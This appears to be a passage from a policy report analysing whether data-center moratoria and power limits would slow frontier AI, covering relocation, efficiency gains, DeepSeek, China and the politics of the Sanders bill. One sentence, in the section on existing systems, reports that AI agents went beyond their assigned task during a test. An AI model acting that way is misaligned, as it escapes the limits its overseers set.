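A developer that moves a project to another US state avoids most of the obstacles to moving abroad. It needs no export license, its model weights stay in the country, and it can often use the same suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of America's speed in building data centers to this freedom to choose friendly states.

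If 5 GW of the 7 GW rebuilt in the example goes to other states six months late and 2 GW goes abroad 16.5 months late, the average delay is still nine months and the loss is still 5.25 GW-years. If a national halt forced all 7 GW abroad, the delay would lose about 9.6 GW-years, and developers would probably rebuild less than 7 GW. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would further reduce the amount rebuilt.

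A move to Finland or Canada would keep the capacity in an allied country, and the November export rule doesn't add either country to its list of restricted destinations. An American company could still own the models it trained there, although the host government would gain the power to tax, inspect and regulate the site. The UAE is a harder case because it is a close US military partner but also an autocracy with ties to China. These political differences matter less for world computing capacity than how much each country can build and how soon.

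Blocked American projects are very unlikely to move to China. China had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it already has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce, so refusing a project in Virginia would not enable a new Chinese campus. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent the displaced capacity, because it requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that provides significant computing to those companies.

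China could still gain relative to the United States. Based on the 2025 shares, the United States had about 5.4 times as much advanced computing as China. If it lost a tenth of its capacity and China's stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 4.8. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that halting construction would cede the field to authoritarian competitors, but their financial model doesn't test this because China isn't one of its ten countries.

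## How efficiency gains change the effect of a power limit

A gigawatt of power supports better AI models each year because chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour and researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. A power limit can therefore slow frontier training without stopping it. How much it slows training depends mostly on whether algorithms would keep improving at their usual pace if developers had less new computing power to test them.

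### Growth with power frozen

The earlier formula for a training run's power, rearranged, gives its computation as power, *P*, times hardware efficiency, *η*, times the length of the run, *T*. Multiplying by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, gives effective compute:

effective compute = *P* × *η* × *A* × *T*

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines gains in *A* by the computation they save. If a new method or better training data lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the computation, *A* triples, and a run that uses as much computation as before counts as three times larger.

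Suppose power for the largest run would have doubled every year, but a limit now freezes it. Hardware efficiency still grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and runs stay the same length. Effective compute then grows each year by a factor of

2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 without the freeze

1.4 × 3 = 4.2 with it

These factors compound, so it is fairer to compare their logarithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that capability scores have risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. The ratio log 4.2 / log 8.4 is 0.67, so about two thirds of the growth rate remains.

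After three years of a freeze on power, effective compute would be 74 times its starting level instead of 593 times. Without the freeze, it would have reached 74 times after two years, so the freeze would have delayed progress by one year. The delay would keep growing by about four months a year. Under a partial limit that let power grow by half each year instead of doubling, effective compute would still grow at 86 percent of the unrestricted rate.

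Longer training runs could make up some of the difference. Extending a 100-day run to the 14 or 15 months that EPRI gives as the useful maximum would offset about two years without growth in power. A developer could do this only once, and its model would come out about a year later.

### The hardware gain depends on buying new chips

The 1.4-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which tracked the best chips available. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a slower rate for machine-learning chips, with efficiency doubling every three years, or growing about 26 percent a year. The slower rate makes little difference to the example, because 66 percent of the growth rate would remain.

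Both rates describe new chips, and installed chips don't become more efficient. Suppose a company's power doubles every year and it keeps each chip for five years. More than half of its chips are less than a year old, and their average efficiency is about 80 percent of the newest model's. If its power then stops growing and it replaces a fifth of its chips each year, the average gradually falls to 57 percent of the newest model's. Over the first five years, average efficiency would grow by about 31 percent a year instead of 40.

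Replacing chips faster would close that gap but cost more. Replacing a fifth of the chips at the hypothetical 500 MW campus costs about $1.8 billion a year, if chips cost the same per megawatt as before. If the law also stopped owners from replacing chips, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill might, only algorithms would improve, and about 52 percent of the growth rate would remain.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

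The threefold rate for algorithms is much less certain than the hardware rate. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to published language models. Their 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. They assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than they estimated.

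More recent estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty so that they could compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, their main estimate is sixfold a year, and alternative methods give 10-fold and 20-fold. The best guess in the newsletter is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

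Experiments give lower rates of efficiency improvement. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With computation held fixed, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Better data reduced the computation needed about 12-fold over the period, and better model designs and training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated 2.1-fold a year at the scale of leading models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical blog post, puts the gain from core algorithms at only about 30 percent a year since 2018. That figure excludes gains from better data and longer context windows, and the post's author claims no expertise in training these models.

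With hardware efficiency growing 1.4-fold and unfrozen power doubling, the rates give:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Growth with freeze | Growth without | Share of growth rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.6× | 46% |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 2.2× | 4.4× | 53% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2.9× | 5.9× | 61% |
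| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 4.2× | 8.4× | 67% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 8.4× | 16.8× | 75% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 14× | 28× | 79% |

If algorithms improve independently of power, a freeze removes about a fifth to a half of the growth rate. But scarce power could push researchers to find savings faster, or leave them without the computing they need to find any.

### Would scarcity speed up innovation?

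Economists have measured how innovation responds to energy prices, mostly by counting patents. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices raised patenting in energy technologies by about 3.5 percent in the long run (an elasticity of about 0.35). Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a stronger response in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), where a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more patents for clean vehicles (an elasticity close to 1).

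By Popp's estimate, doubling the energy price would raise patenting by about 27 percent. If the growth rate of hardware efficiency rose by the same proportion, chip efficiency would grow 1.53-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. With power frozen, effective compute would then grow 4.6-fold a year, keeping 72 percent of its original growth rate instead of 67 percent. This is only an illustration, because a patent count doesn't measure how much energy the inventions save.

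A hard limit on power would also make electricity scarcer than its price suggests. Electricity costs little compared with the computing it supports, so a company that could get no more power would pay far more than the market price for a chip that used less of it. The incentive to improve algorithms would change less, because chips are already so expensive that any method that saves computation is valuable.

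In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) expect limits on computing to slow AI progress somewhat, but they expect more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. That is reasonable, though they don't estimate how much of the loss it would make up.

### DeepSeek and the limits on its chips

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek seems to have developed better algorithms because chips were scarce. US export rules barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At the 1.31 kW per chip that Newkirk and colleagues allowed for H100s, the run drew about 2.7 MW, an eighth of the 22 MW that EPRI gives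 for GPT-4. These figures leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

The eightfold reduction from GPT-4 to DeepSeek's V3 does not clearly show that scarcity sped up DeepSeek's progress. GPT-4 was about two years older, and at the rates in the freeze example, the power needed to match a given model falls about 18-fold in two years. The eightfold figure understates DeepSeek's progress because V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, but that progress was still not obviously faster than the trend.

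Epoch AI makes a similar argument about DeepSeek's later reasoning model, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months on less training compute. This is less surprising if efficiency normally improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation would have saved compute even without export rules, but it requires someone to have already trained the stronger model.

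V3 also uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. This design is older than the export rules. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that it saves a factor of about two, or perhaps three with DeepSeek's refinements, so DeepSeek's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.5.

The chip limits more plausibly explain DeepSeek's workarounds for the slow links. For example, it sent each piece of text to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between machines. This recovered performance it would otherwise have lost to the weaker chips. The same blog post argues that such engineering can recover only a limited amount of performance, because a developer can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity. The case shows that a skilled team can work around a limit, but not that the limit made algorithms improve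 faster, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted chips.

A shortage of chips also differs from a shortage of power. CSIS points out that a country without the best chips can train models on larger clusters of weaker ones. That takes more electricity, so a developer with too little power couldn't use this workaround.

### Algorithmic progress also needs computing

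The freeze example treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of power. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade, and compared Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, with the older LSTM design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

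Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had risen about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a log scale, 88 percent of the gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which save more at larger scale. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than a factor of two each.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without a new idea, because a newer algorithm's advantage over an older one can grow with training compute. In an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year because training compute grows about fourfold annually. By the same relationship, if power stopped growing and better chips raised training compute by only 40 percent a year, the advantage would grow by about 12 percent a year. The researchers warn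 that energy constraints could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The evidence for this is still limited. The largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of computation. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

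Researchers also need computing to find new ideas. Some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, and others help only at large scale, so developers have to test them in experiments that use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Under a freeze, OpenAI could move computing from experiments to final runs, but it would then have fewer new ideas to use in later runs.

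*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress with experiments as its only input. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of experimental computing. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

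Under OpenAI's own spending projections, computing grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown would delay the arrival of an AI system with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

If this model is right, the freeze example is far too optimistic. Without the freeze, raw computation grows 2.8-fold a year (2 × 1.4), and with it only 1.4-fold, which is 33 percent as fast on a log scale. Algorithms slow in the same proportion, so only a third of the total growth rate remains, whatever the original rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version in which researchers' labor contributes. The table adds a middle case in which half of algorithmic growth depends on computing and the rest continues as before:

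| How much of algorithmic growth depends on computing | Algorithmic gain with freeze | Effective compute growth with freeze | Share of growth rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 4.2× | 67% |
| Half | 2.1× | 2.9× | 50% |
| All | 1.4× | 2.0× | 33% |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor can replace research computing from how four companies, including DeepSeek, changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so more or better researchers could largely make up for scarce computing. When they assumed that research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

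The data aren't sufficient to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final runs.

AI systems that do research could weaken the dependence on human labor, but they need electricity too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. For AI's help with research to keep progress accelerating without more computing or people, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, compared with an actual increase of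 about 9 percent. The actual increase per point has been growing, so AI research assistants may offset more of a power limit in future than they would now.

A rule that blocked only the largest campuses would leave many experiments running in smaller buildings, so the result would be closer to the top row of the table. A limit on all AI data centers would slow both experiments and final runs. Algorithmic progress seems very likely to depend partly on computing, so two thirds is probably too high for a limit on all data centers if algorithms improve threefold a year. The evidence isn't good enough to choose a single figure between one third and two thirds.

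### Why efficiency doesn't reduce power use

When a machine becomes more efficient, people often use it more, which cancels part of the energy saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows enough, total energy consumption rises.

Epoch AI reports that AI's total power use has kept rising because demand for computing has grown faster than hardware efficiency. Demand would have grown even if chips had not improved, so the rise in power use doesn't measure the rebound effect, which is the extra demand that efficiency gains cause. Measuring that effect would require estimating how much computing developers would have bought at the old efficiency.

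When a power limit is binding, data centers use efficiency gains to do more computing. Suppose the 500 MW campus can't get a larger connection, and after two years its owner replaces all the chips with ones that are twice as efficient. The campus still draws 500 MW but does twice as much computing. Its power use would fall only if the owner ran out of profitable work for the chips.

Savings in one use can also free power for another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the computation needed to answer users at a given quality falls by about a factor of three each year, mainly because of distillation. Suppose a company divides its power equally between final training runs, experiments and inference. If users' demand stayed the same for a year, the company could move two thirds of its inference power to final training runs, giving them 67 percent more power.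 In practice, users would probably ask for more or longer answers, which would use up some of the savings.

A fixed power limit can therefore protect a local grid while a data center's effective compute still grows each year. At the rates in the freeze example, keeping effective compute constant would require cutting the 500 MW campus to about 119 MW after one year and 28 MW after two.

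## The case for and against tightening these limits to slow AI

Most people who fight a local data center want to protect their bills, water or land. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to slow AI itself. A federal moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up," according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he is worried about jobs, privacy and the power of a few companies, and wants Congress to act before AI outgrows human control. Mother Jones (2026) notes that his bill's emphasis on AI safety distinguishes it from many of the moratorium bills introduced in at least a dozen states.

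The argument for slowing AI this way has five premises:

1. More computing makes AI more dangerous.
2. Developers need new sites to get that computing.
3. The limits would survive lawsuits, lobbying and elections.
4. Developers could replace only part of the lost computing, whether by building elsewhere or by using existing chips differently.
5. People would use the extra time to make AI safer.

Each premise can be partly true, and the benefit shrinks with every one that is weaker than supporters hope.

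### Does more computing mean more danger?

The best support for the first premise is a model by Whitfill and colleagues that ties growth in AI's time horizon to growth in computing. Some opponents of a moratorium also accept this link. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," and they oppose a pause for that reason.

The model assumes that AI systems cannot keep improving their own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. If they can, a halt on new sites might come too late to matter.

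A temporary freeze may also delay AI much less than a lasting change in the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates that if the time horizon took twice as long to double, a system able to do month-long tasks would arrive 4.8 years later. Halving the time horizon once, without changing its growth rate, would delay that system by only 0.6 years. A one-year freeze is closer to a one-time halving than to a lasting slowdown.

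A freeze on data center construction would leave existing AI systems running, and these can also cause harm. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September, partly because a group of AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a test.

### Do developers need the new sites?

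AI companies tell investors that these limits can slow them down. Anthropic, which could spend up to $895.4 billion on computing in the coming years, warned in a securities filing that moratoria could delay or prevent facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, but OpenAI's senior leaders were also privately discussing whether to lower expectations for the next year's capacity the morning after the November election.

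The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI himself, thinks state and local limits mostly don't affect the training of frontier models. He says this training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbors, and he knows of no refusal that has stopped one. He argues that the backlash makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the most capable models keep improving. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked sites elsewhere.

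That seems too low for Texas, which has about a quarter of planned US AI infrastructure. Suppose national AI power would double in a year, and a Texas ban removes a quarter of the addition. Power then reaches 1.75 times its starting level instead of 2. If effective compute normally grows 8.4-fold a year, as in the earlier freeze example, the delay is

ln(2 / 1.75) / ln(8.4) ≈ 0.063 years, or about 23 days

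The delay would be shorter if companies protected their training runs first, and longer if algorithmic progress slowed too. By the same formula, a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a state with less than half a percent of new capacity. Most states would probably have little effect on their own, but Texas could have somewhat more.

### Would the limits hold?

Heatmap found that 40 percent of the data center projects that met local opposition were canceled, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. But Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that opponents mostly win against speculative proposals that had little chance of being built. Opponents failed to stop a frontier-scale campus in Saline Township, Michigan, a large Stargate site backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Local officials voted to reject it, but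 the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let the project go ahead.

A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but also much harder to pass. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They disagree about a moratorium, however, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said it "would be idiocy" (The Washington Times, 2026). President Trump supports the AI industry and would probably veto the bill. In the spring, when Republicans still controlled Congress, one forecaster jokingly put the bill's chances at "less than zero" (Understanding AI).

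Any weaker limit lets developers move projects elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. Two days after the election, Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Google may have planned that site long before the vote, but the announcement shows how much choice a large company still has over where to build. Sanders's bill would ban hardware exports to try to keep companies from building abroad instead.

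### Freezing approvals or halting construction

In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a typical US project takes about two years after approval to get its first chips running. So a freeze on approvals does little at first, because projects approved earlier keep opening, while a halt to construction takes effect immediately.

Suppose each measure lasts for all of 2027, every project takes exactly two years, and none moves abroad:

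| Year | Approval freeze | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Sites open as planned | No sites open |
| 2028 | Sites open as planned | Sites due in 2027 open |
| 2029 | No sites open | Sites due in 2028 open |
| 2030 | Sites due in 2029 and 2030 open | Sites due in 2029 and 2030 open |

The approval freeze delays only the sites due to open in 2029, a year after it ends. Projects that would have won approval during 2027 all get it in January 2028 and open in January 2030, half a year late on average. The construction halt delays those sites by the same amount, and also delays the sites due in 2027 and 2028 by a full year.

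SemiAnalysis and its staff forecast 38 GW of new US data centers in 2027 and about 62 GW in 2028. If 2029 also brings 62 GW, the approval freeze would eliminate 31 GW-years of computing and the construction halt about 131, more than four times as much. These totals cover all data centers, not just those used for AI, and real projects vary. Part of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 still needs approval, so an approval freeze would have some effect before 2029.

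The November votes were mostly about future approvals, so they should take a while to affect capacity. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 anyway and are less sure about 2028 and beyond. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, also expects that local measures won't affect most existing projects, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. This delay makes OpenAI's concern about the following year harder to explain, unless its leaders feared that new governors would stop projects already under way. Texas showed that a governor can do this by withholding the last approval before a site draws grid power.

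If dangerous AI is a year or two away, only a halt to construction or final connections would take effect in time. A halt would also cost more than an approval freeze, because it would leave half-built campuses idle and give their owners stronger legal claims. An approval freeze makes more sense if the danger is expected in the 2030s, provided that legislators keep it in place through two years when it seems to have no effect.

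### Moving chips from inference to training

Even if construction stopped completely, companies could still choose how to use their existing chips. These chips can usually either run a finished model for users or help train a new one. To switch a group of chips from serving users to training, a company sends the users' requests to other chips or to a smaller model, loads the training software and the latest saved copy of the new model, and adds the chips to the training run.

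The main obstacle to training a model in a building designed for inference is the network, which may lack the fast links that a training run needs. The company can instead use the building for work that needs less communication, such as small experiments or the stage of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts many problems and a program scores its answers. This frees the large campus for the final run.

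Suppose a company has 3 GW, divided equally between final training runs, experiments and inference, and that power for training would normally double every year. The power it moves replaces this much normal growth:

| Power moved to final training | Training power afterwards | Growth replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Half of inference | 1.5 GW | 7 months |
| All inference | 2 GW | 12 months |
| All inference and experiments | 3 GW | 19 months |

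If final runs began with only a tenth of the company's power, moving all the rest to them would replace about 40 months of growth. No company would do that, since it would have no customers and no experiments to guide the next model. Moving half of inference is more realistic but still expensive. Half a gigawatt runs about 500,000 H100-class chips, which would rent for around $10.5 billion a year at $2.40 an hour each.

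A freeze would raise that cost by making inference scarcer and more profitable. OpenAI's business grew 70 percent in the third quarter alone, according to The Indian Express, and a company that raises money on such growth can't easily turn customers away. Companies would probably still move some chips from inference to training and raise prices. That could cancel most of the effect of a one-year freeze on the largest training runs, but much less of the effect of a five-year freeze.

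### Would China catch up?

The most common objection to a moratorium is that China would keep building. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum likened it to "a complete capitulation" to China, according to The Washington Times. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* makes a similar argument against New York's pause, but a one-year hold on permits in a state with few frontier sites can hardly decide whether the US or China leads in AI.

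The economist Daniel Lacalle gives a more detailed version of this argument in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (2026). He accepts that the United States is far ahead, with 72 percent of the AI computing installed since 2022 against about 10 percent for China, but he thinks the rate at which a country adds computing matters more than how much it already has.

His own figures allow a test. The US lead is 7.2 to 1. If US computing stopped growing completely, the time China needed to draw level would depend on its growth rate:

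| China's yearly growth | Basis in Lacalle's figures | US lead after one year | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146% | Official count of AI-oriented computing | 2.9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 25% | Power capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 5.8 to 1 | 8.8 |

The true figure is probably between these two estimates. The official count may include many weaker chips, while the power figure doesn't account for improvements in chips and includes ordinary data centers. Under either estimate, the United States would still be ahead after a one-year freeze. If only approvals were frozen, its growth would continue for another two years, but a long halt to construction could end its lead.

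Lacalle also says that China's main constraint is advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. A US freeze would not by itself remove that constraint, but it would leave chipmakers with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for looser controls. Despite his other doubts, Masley therefore thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy.

Sanders presents his export ban as a way to stop the global race. The ban would work much better if China slowed down too, but there is little sign of that. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times treated Amodei's call for slower development as an attempt to hold China back, and that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins."

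### The jump when a freeze ends

Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a freeze on data center construction. Developers could also secure land, order transformers and build power plants, so that computing capacity grows unusually fast once construction resumes.

Suppose a complete halt holds power for the largest training run constant for two years, when it would otherwise have doubled each year. By the end of the third year it would have reached eight times its starting level. If developers catch up fully in that third year, power grows eightfold in twelve months. With chips improving 1.4-fold and algorithms threefold, effective compute grows by

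8 × 1.4 × 3 ≈ 34 times in one year

The normal figure is 8.4. If developers manage only a fourfold increase in power, effective compute still grows about 17-fold.

Fast growth after a freeze could be more dangerous than the same growth spread over three years. Developers learn about a model's faults by testing and using it before they train a much larger one, and a jump would skip some of the sizes in between. But researchers would have had two extra years to study the largest models built before the jump.

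A full catch-up seems unlikely. Chip and turbine manufacturers can't expand their factories quickly, and they would have had less reason to do so during the freeze. Investors would also be warier. Fears of slower construction wiped about $2.5 trillion off the US stock market on the Thursday after the election, according to The Indian Express. A short freeze that everyone expects to end is more likely to cause a jump afterward, because suppliers would keep producing and developers would keep preparing. Congress could limit the jump by capping the megawatts that may open each year after the freeze.

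### Who gains from a shortage of sites

A freeze would make existing data centers more valuable. If the rent for a chip doubled from $2.40 to $4.80 an hour, a startup that rents 1,000 chips all year would pay an extra $21 million, and a company that rents out 100,000 chips would collect an extra $2.1 billion. The largest AI companies would also pay more for what they rent, but many have long contracts or own their sites.

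Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* attacks the moratorium from the left, partly for this reason. It argues that people support a moratorium to stop the concentration of wealth, but that the measure would probably increase that concentration. Jacobin wants democratic oversight of how AI develops instead. Koopman and Frazier, coming from a different political direction, object that the moratorium would let politicians ration computing.

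The concern about concentration is well founded. But frontier training is already so expensive that few newcomers can attempt it, so a freeze would probably do more to hurt smaller AI firms and their customers than to change who leads. Fewer owners might also be easier to regulate. Masley thinks regulators are lucky that frontier models need a few enormous, easy-to-find campuses, and he worries that pressure on those campuses could scatter the work into smaller buildings.

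Sanders and Jacobin both want democratic control of AI, and differ mainly over whether construction should wait for it. Sanders would stop construction until Congress passes safeguards, which gives the industry a reason to accept them. Jacobin would not halt construction, which avoids a harmful shortage but gives up that leverage.

### Would anyone use the time well?

A delay reduces risk only if something useful happens during it. According to 24 Chasa, Amodei wants developers to use the time to make AI systems more reliable, understand them better and let outsiders check their safeguards. Sanders wants Congress to use it to write laws.

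If computing were constrained, safety researchers could keep working while the largest models grew more slowly, so Koopman and Frazier go too far in arguing that such constraints gain no time for safety at all. But those researchers need chips too, and a company short of chips might use them for its next product instead. Scarcity might also push engineers to find more efficient algorithms, which would use up some of the time gained.

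Lacalle doubts that Congress would finish its part, given how long it takes to pass a budget. The federal bill at least ties the end of the moratorium to new laws. A state pause tied to a study of water and the grid, like New York's, could end without any action on AI risk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want to limit

The companies that asked for a slower pace in 2026 want to limit models, but they are still seeking more data centers. In June, while Amodei was arguing that governments should be able to block dangerous systems, a group of financial firms and the chipmaker Broadcom sought about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than 1 GW of computing (Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026)).

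Amodei's September plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by agreements between companies and then between countries. It does not call for companies to stop training new models. He thinks a broad international halt is unlikely soon because governments could not easily verify it. He also says he opposes a blanket moratorium, according to The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece suggesting that his plan would protect established companies.

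OpenAI takes a similar position. On election night its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that keeping people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress," as Gil reports. Three days later the company's finance chief said OpenAI would keep expanding its data centers.

These positions can be consistent, because a company may want to serve more customers while training new models more slowly. But more capacity makes it easier to break a promise to go slowly, since the company could start a larger training run at any time. A limit on construction would still bind a company that changed its mind. The companies' financial interest in growth is a good reason not to treat their silence on construction limits as a judgment about safety.

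AI safety groups have also focused on models. In March, about 200 people joined a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco, where organizers were pleased to "have Bernie on our side," according to Understanding AI. They demanded that each AI company agree to pause if all the others did. Environmental groups have given the construction moratorium much more organized support than AI safety groups have.

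### Would opponents of data centers support AI safety rules?

Some people who doubt that a moratorium would slow AI much still favor it for its political effects. They argue that a country willing to stop data center construction would be more willing to restrict AI directly, and that researchers, investors and other governments would see a first ban as a sign that stricter ones may follow. By this argument, a moratorium could help even if most projects moved elsewhere.

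Sanders's record fits this account. He went from the moratorium to a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). In November the environmental site Resilience published *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), which proposes limits on AI itself. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, from a partner group of Food & Water Watch, also calls for both measures. But Sanders cited AI risk from the start, so his later bill doesn't show that the moratorium changed anyone's mind.

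The wider coalition has other priorities. More than 500 groups signed a letter calling for a national moratorium, and Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* quotes a passage from it about pollution, water, electricity prices, jobs and economic concentration. Masley points to a Heatmap poll in which very few opponents of data centers gave a reason related to AI safety when asked to explain their opposition in their own words. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between people protesting a local data center and researchers who study AI risk.

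People can support a safety rule they didn't think of themselves. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Common Dreams, 79 percent of voters put AI safety ahead of innovation. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans told Politico's pollsters there is at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose main concern is its members' work, endorsed a California AI safety bill in 2024. Broad support for some kind of AI safety law therefore seems likely, though answering a poll takes far less effort than campaigning for years.

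The alliance could also hurt AI safety. Masley expects voters to see a candidate who bans data centers as tougher on AI than one who regulates models, so a politician could take credit for a ban without regulating models. Safety advocates who repeat exaggerated claims about water could lose the trust of people they need later. And if voters see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause, Republicans may reject it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 85 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, so the issue isn't yet purely partisan.

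AI companies can also try to divide the coalition. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the electricity and energy infrastructure costs of data centers it owns, limit nondisclosure agreements with officials, plan water use with each community, and invest in local services such as schools and childcare. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) describes a similar effort across the industry. Such offers could satisfy residents who worry about bills without addressing other opponents' fear of losing control of AI.

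Sanders plans to bring back his superintelligence bill in January 2027. It would create a federal AI department and make companies suspend work on advanced models until regulators set safety requirements. Because the bill restricts the models directly, companies could not avoid it by moving a data center to another state or shifting chips from inference to training. The number of groups that signed the moratorium letter and also campaign for this bill will be better evidence of a lasting coalition than any of these polls.
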